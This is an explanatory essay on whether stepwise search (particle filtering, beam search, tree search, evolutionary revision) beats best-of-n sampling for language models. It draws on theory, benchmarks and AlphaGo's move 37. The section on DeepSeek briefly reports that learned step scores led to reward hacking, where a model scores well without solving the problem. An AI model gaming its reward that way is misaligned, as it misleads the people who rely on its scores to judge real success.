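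The search time depends on how accurate the scores are. Suppose the outcome score is exact and every step score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. For a text of H steps, the walk comes close to the desired distribution after about H² × (1 + ε)⁴ moves, ignoring logarithmic factors and the computation needed to draw candidates. The walk may end at an unfinished text, so the search may have to repeat it about H times. The total number of moves therefore grows roughly as H³, or as H² with a refinement. For 100 steps, H³ is a million. If the search draws whole texts instead, the number of samples it needs can grow exponentially with H.

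This guarantee holds only if the score is zero at every dead end, because only zero is within a constant factor of zero. A step score that passes even 1% of hopeless texts breaks this condition.

The researchers also prove a weaker result for scores that are accurate only on average over texts from the desired distribution. The number of moves then grows as H⁵, and the result guarantees only that most desirable texts don't become too rare. With H = 20, scores off by a factor of 2 on average, and 10% of the desired distribution left out, each remaining text is guaranteed to keep at least 1/38,400 of its proper probability. The factor of 38,400 is large, but it grows only in proportion to H.

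A score for unfinished text can be accurate on the base model's own texts and still fail to guide a search. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a score that is almost perfect on average over those texts but gives no information about the right continuation once the search has reached a rare, promising beginning. This is a serious problem for scores trained on ordinary samples, because a successful search soon reaches text that those samples don't cover.

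The information the score uses also matters. When the model wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB succeeded more often than the forward-only search if the score used information from every token so far, but not if it used only the model's internal state at the latest token.

*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) describes VGB as a special case of a random process that can rewind to earlier states. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts VGB to models that fill in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. The adapted method goes back by masking a position again.

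### How much error can any search tolerate?

A cleverer algorithm can't compensate for an arbitrarily bad score. In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) proved limits for any method that samples steps from the base model, looks up scores for unfinished texts, and returns only text whose steps it sampled. They measure a score by its Bellman error, the mismatch described above between a text's score and its average score one step later. An error of e means the two never differ by more than a factor of 1 + e.

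Suppose a text has T steps and the score can change by a factor of up to L at each one. If the Bellman error is not limited, the work needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as L^(2T/3), which is about 10⁴⁰ for L = 4 and T = 100. With a Bellman error of e, the lower bound grows as (1 + e)^(2T/3). Both bounds apply even to methods whose output distribution only has to be within a total variation distance of 1/3 from the desired one.

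The proof uses problems in which most of the desired probability is on outputs that can be reached only through a hidden sequence of choices. The scores are too vague to narrow down the sequence, and each attempt can test only one. By the union bound, the chance of finding the right sequence is therefore at most the number of attempts divided by the number of possible sequences.

Zhu and Lu also proved that particle filtering succeeds with enough particles and that the number required contains the factor (1 + e)^(6(T − 1)). The table gives both factors for T = 100.

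| Bellman error per step (e) | Growth factor that no method can avoid | Growth factor sufficient for particle filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 370 |
| 0.1 | 575 | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁷⁸ |

The gap between the columns is large, so the work actually needed at an error of 10% is uncertain. But if the error is about 1/T, the first factor stays below 2 and the second below about 400, however long the text is. The total work for particle filtering is then proportional to L⁶ × T², divided by the acceptable total variation distance. This is polynomial in the length, though L⁶ is already 4,096 for L = 4.

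As in the 20-step arithmetic, the error must be on the order of 1/T, where T is the number of steps, so a solution five times as long needs a step score with a fifth of the errors. For a forward-only search that keeps one text, Zhu and Lu bound the total variation distance by 2Te, where e is the error. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so with 100 steps the bound is informative only if the error is below 0.5%.

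Zhu and Lu's lower limit is consistent with the guarantee for VGB because the two results measure error differently. VGB's guarantee allows every score to be wrong by a factor of 2, regardless of length. Its condition compares each score with the true value, so the total error can never exceed that fixed factor. The Bellman error compares a score only with scores one step later, so a 10% mismatch at each of 100 steps, always in the same direction, can make the first score wrong by a factor of about 14,000. The lower limit covers such cases, which VGB's guarantee excludes.

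### Particle filtering with imperfect scores

Golowich, Chen and colleagues improved the guarantee for particle filtering by requiring the score to be accurate only on average. In *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026), they show that with N particles and H steps, the total variation distance from the desired distribution is at most

√(H² × C × (1 + D) / N),

where C is per-step coverage and D measures how far the score's preferences among unfinished texts are from the ideal ones. D is zero for a perfect score. For 20 steps, a coverage of 4 and a perfect score, a distance of 0.1 takes 160,000 particles.

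That number is very cautious if you need only one solution. In the 20-step problem with a perfect score, 20 particles would finish with a correct solution 94% of the time. The number is more cautious because the guarantee has to hold for every problem with the same coverage, and because it is for a representative sample rather than one correct solution.

Particle filtering is also easier to run in parallel than VGB. All the particles can take their next step at the same time, so the search needs only about H rounds of computation. VGB makes its moves one after another, and their number grows at least as fast as H².

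Some of particle filtering's inefficiency comes from the method itself. Golowich and colleagues prove that even with a perfect score, it can need a number of particles proportional to √H to sample accurately, while a forward-only search could do so with one text. Particle filtering keeps a fixed number of particles, so whether one survives depends on which others are present. The researchers remove this dependence with a variant that accepts or rejects each new particle separately.

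They also prove a limit for every particle method that chooses its particles without using scores from later steps. If the score can be wrong by a constant factor (about 20 in their proof), no fixed number of particles is enough for all lengths, even when per-step coverage is only 2. The required number grows at least as fast as log H / (4 log log H), where H is the number of steps. This growth is so slow that the formula gives little more than one particle for a million steps. The result matters mainly because it shows that a method must look ahead or go back in some way to avoid the dependence on length altogether.

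These theorems are all about reproducing a distribution, which may be the wrong standard for solving problems. Golowich and colleagues tested particle filtering on ten problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, using a 7-billion-parameter model trained to score partial solutions. They varied how sharply the scores separated good partial solutions from bad ones and estimated D for each setting. Accuracy was often higher when D was larger, the opposite of what the theory would suggest. The researchers suspect that sharper scores remove more of the wrong partial solutions but also discard some of the correct ones. This makes the sample less representative, but the search can still find a correct answer if at least one route to it remains.

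## Does stepwise search beat best-of-n in experiments?

Stepwise search has beaten best-of-n in several experiments, mostly by modest margins, and has tied or lost in others. The results are hard to compare because researchers measure budgets differently. They may count complete answers, calls to the model, tokens or dollars, and they often leave out the computation used to judge unfinished text. The results also depend on how the final answer is chosen. Some researchers count a problem as solved if any of n samples is correct, while others use a fallible score to pick one sample, which puts best-of-n at a disadvantage.

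### The Game of 24

In May 2023, Yao and colleagues tested tree-of-thoughts with GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard puzzles. The search built each solution from three equations and kept the best partial solutions after each equation.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Tokens generated per puzzle | Reported cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step-by-step attempt | 4% | – | – |
| Majority vote over 100 step-by-step attempts | 9% | – | – |
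| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% | 1,800 | $0.13 |
| Best of 100 step-by-step attempts | 49% | 6,700 | $0.47 |
| Tree-of-thoughts, keeping one partial solution | 45% | – | – |
| Tree-of-thoughts, keeping five | 74% | 5,500 | $0.74 |

The best-of-100 rows count a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 attempts was correct, so the baseline didn't have to pick out the correct one. The search's reported token count and cost are inconsistent, because it generated fewer tokens than the step-by-step baseline but cost more. At the prices that explain the other rows, its tokens would cost about $0.37, half the reported amount. If the reported cost is right, the search used about 1.6 times as much compute as the baseline. Even then, best-of-n with 160 attempts would be expected to solve at most 66% of the puzzles (the figure if all were equally hard), so the search did better whichever figure is right.

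Improving the proposals helped more than improving the judgements. When the weaker GPT-3.5 did both the proposing and the judging, the search solved 19% of the puzzles. Using GPT-4 only as the judge raised this to 31%, while using it only to propose equations raised it to 64%.

Yao and colleagues also tried 20 small crosswords, without giving the methods equal budgets. A depth-first search of up to 100 steps got 60% of the words right, compared with 15.6% for an average single attempt. A version that could not backtrack got only 20%. The judge sometimes rejected correct entries because GPT-4 did not recognise rare words such as "agend". When the researchers turned off pruning based on these judgements, the search came across the correct solution to four crosswords, three of which the normal version could not solve within its 100 steps. But pruning saved a great deal of work, and without it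 the search got fewer words right overall.

Tree-of-thoughts had little room to improve accuracy on easier tasks. It raised accuracy from 86% to 90% on 100 school mathematics questions, and from 82% to 83% on 100 questions that depended mainly on general knowledge.

The Game of 24 may also make this kind of search look more effective than it would on other tasks. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, call the game somewhat contrived, because considering many options helps and the steps are fairly obvious. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) reports a higher success rate on the game than tree-of-thoughts, with one call to the model instead of several hundred. Its prompt leads the model to try and abandon options within one long text, so a search doesn't always need a separate program to run it.

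### Beam search and errors in the step score

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. The base model was Google's PaLM 2-S*, and a learned step score guided the search. Both methods had the same budget, which ranged from 4 to 256 generated answers. The budget excludes the compute used for scoring but includes the extra text that lookahead search generates before scoring a step.

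Beam search did much better than best-of-n at small budgets. As the budget grew, its lead shrank, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worse than both at the same budget.

The researchers also used 2,048 samples per problem to sort the problems into five levels of difficulty, and compared best-of-n with a beam search of width 4.

| Difficulty | Result |
|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 (easiest) | Beam search got worse as its budget grew; best-of-n did not |
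| Levels 3 and 4 | Beam search consistently did better than best-of-n |
| Level 5 (hardest) | Neither method made much progress |

Beam search probably lost because it found texts that the step score overrated. Some solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others stopped after one or two steps. On easy problems the model often answers correctly anyway, so a stronger search can improve little and has more chances to pick solutions that the score overrates.

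Stepwise search is more exposed than best-of-n to the judge's mistakes because its selection compounds over steps, which is also how it reaches rare correct solutions. With a width of 4, the search keeps the top quarter of its candidates after each step and extends each of them in four ways. One round can therefore make an overrated kind of text four times as common, and ten rounds can make it about a million times as common. Best-of-n with 256 samples can make such text at most 256 times as likely.

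The results at level 5 are more surprising, because stepwise search should have its largest advantage when correct answers are very rare. The step score's training data may explain them. The researchers trained the score on the base model's own completions of partial solutions, which provide very little training signal when almost all of them fail.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) first tried a score trained on human ratings of GPT-4's solutions, but even best-of-n easily found wrong solutions that scored well, perhaps because PaLM 2, the model used in the experiments, writes differently from GPT-4. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) also found that the choice of step score strongly affects a search's results. It recommends choosing the search method to suit the score as well as the model and the problem.

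### When a wider beam does worse

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran the same beam search with two scores. One was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model (lower is better). The other came from a model trained to judge steps of mathematical reasoning. The test had 5,975 questions on ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic.

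| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Trained score, width 1 | Trained score, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

At width 4, the search generated 16 candidates per step and kept four, while at width 1 it generated only one. The budgets were therefore far from equal, and the experiment had no best-of-n baseline. It shows that whether search helps can depend on the score, but it doesn't show that search beats best-of-n. The losses are also uncertain, since the standard error of Llama's 54.3% is 3.4 points.

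Dalal and colleagues explain the losses by the noise in the score. Suppose one of n candidates is correct and its true quality is higher than that of the others by Δ, while the score adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each. The highest-scoring wrong candidate then gets a lucky bonus of about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). This bonus exceeds the correct candidate's advantage once n is larger than

1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²).

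The limit is about 8 candidates if Δ is twice the noise and 91 if it is three times the noise, so a small improvement in the score allows a much wider search.

This noise can't fully explain the losses. If it is independent and equally large for every candidate, the correct one still has the best chance of ranking first, so choosing by score can't do worse than choosing at random from the same candidates. If the losses are real, the score must have systematically favoured some wrong steps. Perplexity could easily do so, since predictable text scores well whether or not it is correct.

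### Particle filtering on mathematics problems

Most benchmark results are averages, which can hide individual problems on which search does harm, so Golowich and colleagues compared particle filtering with best-of-n on each MATH-500 problem. They ran each method 100 times per problem, with 32 particles or 32 independent samples per run. A Qwen2.5 model with roughly a billion parameters wrote the solutions, and a 7-billion-parameter model scored them. Both methods returned the highest-scoring finished solution.

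Particle filtering was at least as accurate as best-of-n on the vast majority of problems, and results were similar on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Both methods generated similar numbers of solutions, but this comparison doesn't count the computation used by the judge, which was several times larger than the model it guided.

The accuracy of the step score did not predict how well particle filtering solved mathematics problems. In the ten-problem test described earlier, it often solved more problems with scores that were further from the ideal. In a more controlled test, the search had to make a model's output under one prompt resemble its output under another. There, more accurate step scores brought the output closer to the desired distribution, as the theory predicts. Particle filtering also did better than best-of-n in this kind of test, with between 2 and 128 particles.

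### Searching over complete answers and plans

A partial program usually can't run, so searches over programs often revise complete drafts, as the adaptive tree search of Inoue and colleagues does. The next table gives the percentage of problems each method solved with 128 calls to the model. The last column shows one of the three adaptive versions they tested.

| Benchmark and model | Repeated sampling | Standard tree search | Adaptive tree search |
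|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o | 37.8 | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-V3 | 40.7 | 43.2 | 43.0 |
| CodeContest, GPT-4o | 37.9 | 37.5 | 40.6 |
| CodeContest, DeepSeek-V3 | 43.2 | 43.8 | 44.6 |
| ARC-AGI, GPT-4o | 15.0 | 9.0 | 12.3 |
| ARC-AGI, DeepSeek-V3 | 18.6 | 14.0 | 16.0 |

Adaptive search was slightly better than repeated sampling on both sets of programming problems. Repeated sampling did better on ARC-AGI, where a program has to reproduce a rule hidden in visual patterns. Guessing a new rule probably helps more there than revising a program built on the wrong one. But with DeepSeek-V3 and a budget of up to 512 calls, adaptive search kept improving and overtook repeated sampling, which began to level off.

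Stepwise search and best-of-n can use different amounts of compute and time even with the same number of model calls. For each revision, the model has to process the earlier answer and its feedback, and it can't start until they exist, whereas independent samples can all run at once.

Wang and colleagues searched over plans instead. Their program, PlanSearch, prompts the model for three to six observations about a problem, then for further observations based on small groups of the first ones. It then turns the results into plans and the plans into programs. On LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 41.4% of problems with one attempt. With 200 submissions, it solved 60.6% by repeated sampling and 77.0% with PlanSearch. Both methods submitted the same number of programs, but PlanSearch also had to generate the observations and plans.

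PlanSearch improves results by making the proposals more varied. It tests finished programs and does not depend on a step score to discard bad plans. In another test, GPT-4o-mini wrote five ideas for each of 75 problems and 25 programs for each idea. The success rate for each idea tended towards either 0% or 100%. Success on these problems therefore depended mainly on the idea, and the model could usually turn a good idea into a working program. Ordinary sampling often produced small variations of the same wrong idea.

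### Tree search against majority voting

*Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared Monte Carlo tree search with majority voting on AIME and LiveCodeBench. Each method had a compute budget of 64 calls per problem. The model that wrote the answers also judged the steps.

| Model | AIME, voting | AIME, tree search | LiveCodeBench, voting | LiveCodeBench, tree search |
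|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.3% | 30.0% | 27.8% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.3% | 38.3% | 26.3% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 46.7% | 43.3% | 29.4% | 34.0% |

The AIME results are roughly tied, with differences of one or two problems out of the 60 from two years of the competition. Tree search beat voting on programming with all three models, but voting is a weak baseline there. Two correct programs are seldom identical, so votes are hard to count, and voting added only 1.1 to 1.5 points to the accuracy of a single attempt. Best-of-n with a good test of the programs would have been a stronger baseline. The paper's own method, which recombines drafts, did at least as well as tree search on every test.

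Judging can also take up a large share of a search's model calls. Pendurkar and Sharon gave several search algorithms the same limit on calls to the model and tested them on stacking blocks, logical deduction and sorting. Their Levin tree search, which uses the model's own probabilities and no separate judge, matched or beat tree-of-thoughts' beam search and depth-first search. They did not include best-of-n in this comparison, so the result is evidence only about how a search should use its calls.

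### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

The company DeepSeek tried step scores and Monte Carlo tree search while developing its reasoning model R1, and abandoned both. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes them as unsuccessful attempts from early in the project.

Step scores had three problems, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) also describes in its reconstruction of DeepSeek's project. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and hard to judge whether one is correct. A learned judge also leads to reward hacking, in which the model learns to get high scores without solving the problem. Retraining the judge to prevent this takes more compute and complicates the work. DeepSeek found step scores good at ranking finished answers and useful for guiding a search, but dropped them because these benefits were small compared with the compute and complexity they added to large-scale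 training.

DeepSeek took the idea of using tree search from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two of DeepMind's game-playing programs. It planned to search for good answers, train both the model and its value function on them, and search again with the improved pair. But text offers exponentially more possible continuations than chess, and the value function influences every step, so its errors directly affect the result. DeepSeek found it hard to train a good enough value function, which must learn to judge early steps from finished attempts. Without one, repeating the cycle did not keep improving the model. This account explains a decision about training and does not compare tree search with best-of-n at equal compute.

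Xu and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale when they trained Llama models to answer questions that required several Wikipedia searches. With ordinary sampling, 93% of the groups of eight attempts contained no success, so the model learned nothing from those groups. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 4.0% before training to 2.1% after. When they used tree search to produce the attempts, accuracy rose only to 4.3%, and each training step took six times as long.

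DeepSeek instead trained R1-Zero, the first version of its model, with simple rules that checked the final answer and the format. Models trained this way can write long passages of reasoning in which they test an idea, reject it and try another. A single sample can then contain its own search, much as in *Algorithm of Thoughts*. This makes best-of-n a stronger baseline and leaves less for an outside search to correct.

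The 2026 benchmark comparisons provide little evidence about models that use long reasoning. Golowich's and Dalal's teams used ordinary instruction-following models for their mathematics and reasoning tests, and Xu's team turned off Qwen3's long reasoning. Xu and colleagues did use GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning to pack circles and arrange points, but they compared only programs that repeatedly revise earlier solutions and did not test independent sampling.

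### Which tasks favour stepwise search?

Stepwise search does best when a short check can show whether an attempt can still succeed. In the Game of 24, only the remaining numbers matter, and a few trials often show whether they can make 24. Most ordinary attempts go wrong at the first equation, so discarding them there saves much of the work. A mathematical argument is harder to judge because every line may be correct even though the approach will fail. In programming, a poor plan may look reasonable until someone runs the finished program.

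Longer solutions increase both the possible gain from stepwise search and the risk that the judge's errors will ruin it. In the earlier 20-step example, a judge that passed 10% of wrong steps cut the chance of success to 0.5%. With only three steps, as in the Game of 24, the same judge would leave it at 46%. Best-of-n is still practical at that length, since about 64 samples give it a 63% chance of including a correct solution. At 20 steps, best-of-n would need far too many samples, but stepwise search would need a much better judge. This is likely one reason that experiments with learned or prompted judges have mostly shown modest gains.

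The problem must also be hard enough to leave room for improvement, but not so hard that the model proposes nothing useful. This fits the results on MATH, where beam search helped at the middle levels of difficulty, and the results with GPT-3.5, where a better judge could help only a little because the proposals were poor.

### Does higher accuracy mean rarer outputs?

Higher accuracy does not show that a search reached rarer outputs. Suppose a model solves each problem in a benchmark one time in ten. Among 32 samples, at least one is correct 97% of the time, but a poor judge may pick a correct one only 60% of the time. A stepwise search that raises accuracy to 70% would be a real improvement, but it would only have found answers that the model already writes regularly.

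Even when the baseline gets credit for any correct sample, a large difference in accuracy can correspond to a small difference in rarity. Tree-of-thoughts solved 74% of its puzzles, while 100 independent attempts per puzzle solved 49%. If all the puzzles were equally hard, 200 attempts would reach 74%. They surely were not, so best-of-n would need more, but from the two percentages alone we can infer only a twofold advantage, or 1 bit. By the same calculation, repeated sampling would need at least 316 submissions to match PlanSearch's 200. On MATH, choosing the best search settings for each level of difficulty nearly matched best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute, a gain of up to 2 bits. By comparison, the gain was about 37 bits in the 20-step example with a perfect judge.

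A direct test would first estimate how often the base model solves each problem. It would then run the search on problems that the model solves far less than once in N samples, where N is the search's budget, and count how many the search solves. Of the experiments here, the one on MATH comes closest, because it measured difficulty with 2,048 samples per problem. Beam search made little progress on the hardest problems in that experiment.

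## Has search produced outputs that the model alone would almost never give?

Answering this question requires knowing how often the model produces such an output without search, which researchers seldom report. The best-known estimate comes from the board game Go.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then one of the strongest professional Go players, four games to one. Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the program's 37th move in game two astonished the commentators, nearly all of whom thought a human would never play it. After the match, Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance that a human would have played it at 1 in 10,000.

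Google attributed the figure only to "our data", and Dean reports that engineers estimated it by looking into the algorithm. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a policy network in AlphaGo that could supply such a number directly. It was trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human expert's next move, and the search used its probabilities as priors. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that the version that played Lee was similar in most respects but had larger networks. The figure therefore very probably came from that version's policy network, although Google's post doesn't name it.

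A player that drew its moves from AlphaGo's policy network would almost never have chosen move 37 in that position. The search could choose it because it also estimated how likely each move was to lead to a win. It averaged two estimates, one from a value network that predicted the winner and one from a fast simulation that played the game to its end. A high enough average could outweigh the very low probability the policy network gave a move, which led the search to explore that move more often. AlphaGo then played the move it had explored most.

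It could do so only after the search had tried the move. In the earlier example with a prior of 1 in 10,000, the PUCT rule first tried the move after about 440,000 visits. AlphaGo Zero, a later version, ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, so 440,000 would have taken it less than two minutes. If the version that played Lee searched at a similar speed, it had time for that many in a match with two hours on the clock.

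Move 37 is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. A probability of 1 in 10,000 is only 13 bits, and 10,000 draws from the policy network would have had a 63% chance of including the move. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so those with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less can together account for up to 2.5%. A player drawing 75 moves per game from the network could make one or two such moves each game, and most would be mistakes. Move 37 was unusual because it was both improbable and good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a strong open-source program, would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

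Google gave the same estimate, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won. The policy network chose a move in 3 milliseconds without looking ahead, while Lee could think for minutes, so its probabilities are a poor guide to what a strong player might find after long thought. The network's first choice matched the expert's move 57% of the time, but that doesn't show whether people play the moves it rates at 1 in 10,000 as rarely as that.

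The gain from search is larger over a whole game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 points with search and 3,055 when it played its network's most probable move. By the Elo formula, a 2,130-point gap means the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program. The full program would win half its games against a copy of itself, so search made a win about 100,000 times as likely, a gain of nearly 17 bits. Spread over 75 moves, that is less than a quarter of a bit per move. The figure is an extrapolation, because the ratings come from games among several programs and nobody has tested the formula at such odds. But it covers a whole target set, which is every game that beats the full program.

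Go has two advantages over text. The program can list every legal move, and every game has a winner, so even weak players produce plenty of wins from which to train a value network. Silver, Huang and colleagues trained theirs on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program played against itself. Hard proofs offer far fewer successes to learn from. Google DeepMind (2026) wrote that its latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, but it didn't specify which or measure how rare the resulting outputs were.

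### Search over models that imitate human players

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) measured how far search moved a model away from the people it imitated. They wanted play that was both strong and human-like, whereas AlphaGo's developers wanted the strongest possible play.

For chess, they used models that other researchers had trained, each on about 10 million online games at a different skill level. For Go, they trained a model on about 73,000 professional games. They then ran tree search with 50 simulations per move and varied c, the constant that multiplies the prior in the PUCT rule. A very large c keeps the search close to the human-imitating model, while a c near zero lets it follow its value estimates. They cite a 2020 proof by Grill and colleagues that this kind of search approximately maximises expected value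 minus a penalty for KL divergence from the prior. A larger c strengthens the penalty.

The table shows how often the program's first choice matched the move that a person actually made.

| Players | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
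| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

A little search made the program's play more human, but too much made it less human. With some settings, the program predicted people's moves better than the original model did and also beat that model in more than 90% of games. This is probably because people plan ahead, and a network trained to imitate their moves captures that planning only partly. The strongest chess model played hundreds of rating points below the people it was imitating. Search can therefore make a model much stronger without making its moves more unusual. These wins are not rare outputs, since the original model wins half its games against itself.

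Jacob and colleagues made the penalty explicit for Diplomacy, a game in which seven players write their orders at the same time. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best strategy under the penalty gives each action a probability proportional to

(probability that a human chooses it) × e^(value / λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose one action 10,000 times as often as another. The rarer action becomes equally likely only if its value is higher by λ × ln 10,000, or 9.2λ. Scores in this game run from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.1, the rarer action needs an advantage of 0.92, which is almost the difference between losing everything and winning outright. With λ = 0.001, an advantage of 0.009 is enough.

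At λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders as accurately as the imitation model did, and its average score against six copies of that model was 1.4 times what the model itself would get. Compared with a search with no penalty, the program at λ = 0.001 scored about 5% higher and predicted people about 6% better. The weak penalty improved play, perhaps because the other players in these tests also behaved like people.

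Besides the penalty, a limit on the search's options kept play close to human. On each turn, the search considered at most 30 actions per player, drawn from those that the imitation model rated most likely. An action with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would seldom be among them, however small λ was.

### Programs improved by repeated revision

Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, and open-source successors such as ShinkaEvolve, search over computer programs. They store a collection of programs, give one or more to a language model, and ask for a better version. They then run the new program, score its result, and keep it if it scores well.

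This is stepwise search in which each step is a revision. Suppose a good program is 30 improvements away from the first draft, and each revision has a 1 in 20 chance of making the next improvement. A search that keeps only the improvements needs about 600 revisions on average. Without selection, a chain of 30 revisions would make all 30 improvements only about once in 10³⁹ tries.

The 1 in 10³⁹ figure is the probability of one chain. The model might reach the same program by many other chains, or write it in one attempt, so the probability that it would write the program from the first prompt could be far higher. Finding that probability would require a separate measurement.

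Every draft is a complete program that the search can run, but its score has to reward partial progress. If drafts were scored only as successes or failures, the first 29 improvements would all get the same score. There must also be a sequence of revisions in which each one produces a draft the search will keep.

Xu and colleagues tested several of these systems on packing 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each run had 100 rounds of revision and $50 of model usage. The table shows the best result from three runs with each language model.

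| System | GPT-5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 2.541 | 2.541 | 2.542 |
| GEPA | 2.541 | 2.541 | 2.541 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.565 | 2.595 | 2.536 |
| ShinkaEvolve with Xu and colleagues' method | 2.632 | 2.623 | 2.600 |

The best human result was 2.634. AlphaEvolve reached 2.635 with far more compute, and it also narrowly beat the best human results on two similar problems. OpenEvolve and GEPA stopped at almost exactly 2.541 with all three language models, probably because that value belongs to a packing that small revisions can't improve, so a better one requires a larger and less probable change.

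Xu and colleagues' method makes larger changes by recombining drafts. It can merge two drafts, delete part of one, move a single part from one draft into another, or join the beginning of one to the end of another. It also has the model split the problem into sub-goals that a program can check, which gives credit for partial progress.

They published one complete lineage, for a question instead of a program. The question asked for the record label of the artist who originally recorded *Back to Bedlam*.

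1. One draft searched for the album's label and answered Atlantic Records, which was wrong.
2. A second draft searched for the career of the artist, James Blunt. It found that both Custard Records and Atlantic Records were involved, but it also gave a wrong answer. It received a score of 0.3 for its partial progress.
3. The search replaced a step of the first draft with the corresponding step of the second. The new draft gave the correct answer, Custard Records.

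Xu and colleagues believe that neither draft would have reached the right answer if the model had only extended it. They didn't report how often plain sampling answers this question correctly. The two models they trained on such questions began with success rates of 4.0% and 6.6%, so a few dozen samples might have included a correct answer. AlphaEvolve's circle-packing result was better than anything people had found, but again nobody reported how often its language model would write an equally good program in a single attempt.

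### Does extending text keep it in a narrow band of surprisal?

Xu and colleagues think that best-of-n and tree search can only produce text whose surprisal is close to the model's average, much like the typical set, because both methods build a text by adding to its end. They recombine drafts partly because they think splicing can produce text outside this narrow range. If they are right, stepwise search might be unable to reach very unusual outputs.

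Xu and colleagues start from the fact, described earlier, that the surprisal per token of a long plain sample is close to the average entropy of the next-token distributions along it. Each distribution's entropy depends on the text so far. They assume that this entropy never exceeds κ nats after the first token, so the average entropy along a text can vary by at most κ nats per token. For any margin ε greater than κ, the probability that a sample's surprisal per token differs from the model's average by more than ε then falls exponentially with length.

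The band in this argument is wide. The entropy never exceeds κ, so the average can't either (apart from the first token), and for a long text a margin larger than κ extends the band down to zero. The upper edge can be very high because κ must be at least as large as the entropy at the most uncertain point in any text. If the average is 0.2 nats per token and the entropy at the most uncertain point is 3 nats, the band runs from 0 to at least 3.2 nats per token. The argument therefore rules out only samples with extremely high surprisal.

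The second half of the argument is that splicing makes text less likely, because a passage the model wrote to follow one beginning is usually a less likely continuation of another. Xu and colleagues assume that each token carries at least ρ nats of information about the next, and they show that each join raises the expected surprisal by at least ρ. To guarantee that some spliced texts leave the band, the number of joins times ρ must exceed ε times the number of tokens. But ρ can't exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 10.8 nats for GPT-2. If ε is 1 nat per token, a 500-token text would need at least 47 joins, but a crossover makes only one. Xu and colleagues call the argument an intuition, not a formal theory.

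To measure the effect, they drew 4,000 samples from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 problems and calculated the surprisal per token. The median was 0.16 nats. They defined the band as the 10th to 90th percentile, or 0.079 to 0.301 nats per token. Then they made new candidates from these samples in three ways.

| How they made the candidate | Below the band | In the band | Above the band |
|---|---|---|---|
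| Extending the beginning of a sample | 8.0% | 81.8% | 10.2% |
| Splicing in a passage from another sample | 0.6% | 66.4% | 33.0% |
| Asking the model to rewrite the text using that passage | 1.7% | 71.0% | 27.3% |

Splicing raises surprisal, but a text above the band is not unusual for the model, since about 10% of the original samples lie there by definition. Splicing makes such texts about three times as common, a gain of less than 2 bits. The band is also much wider than it looks. Over 500 tokens, it runs from about 40 to 150 nats, so its most probable texts are about 10⁴⁸ times as probable as its least probable ones.

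Neither the derivation nor the experiment tests tree search. Xu and colleagues title this part of their argument "Generation and tree search stay within the shell", but the proof covers only texts drawn from the model without selection. The extensions in the experiment were also plain samples, with no judge choosing among them, so it is unsurprising that they resembled other plain samples.

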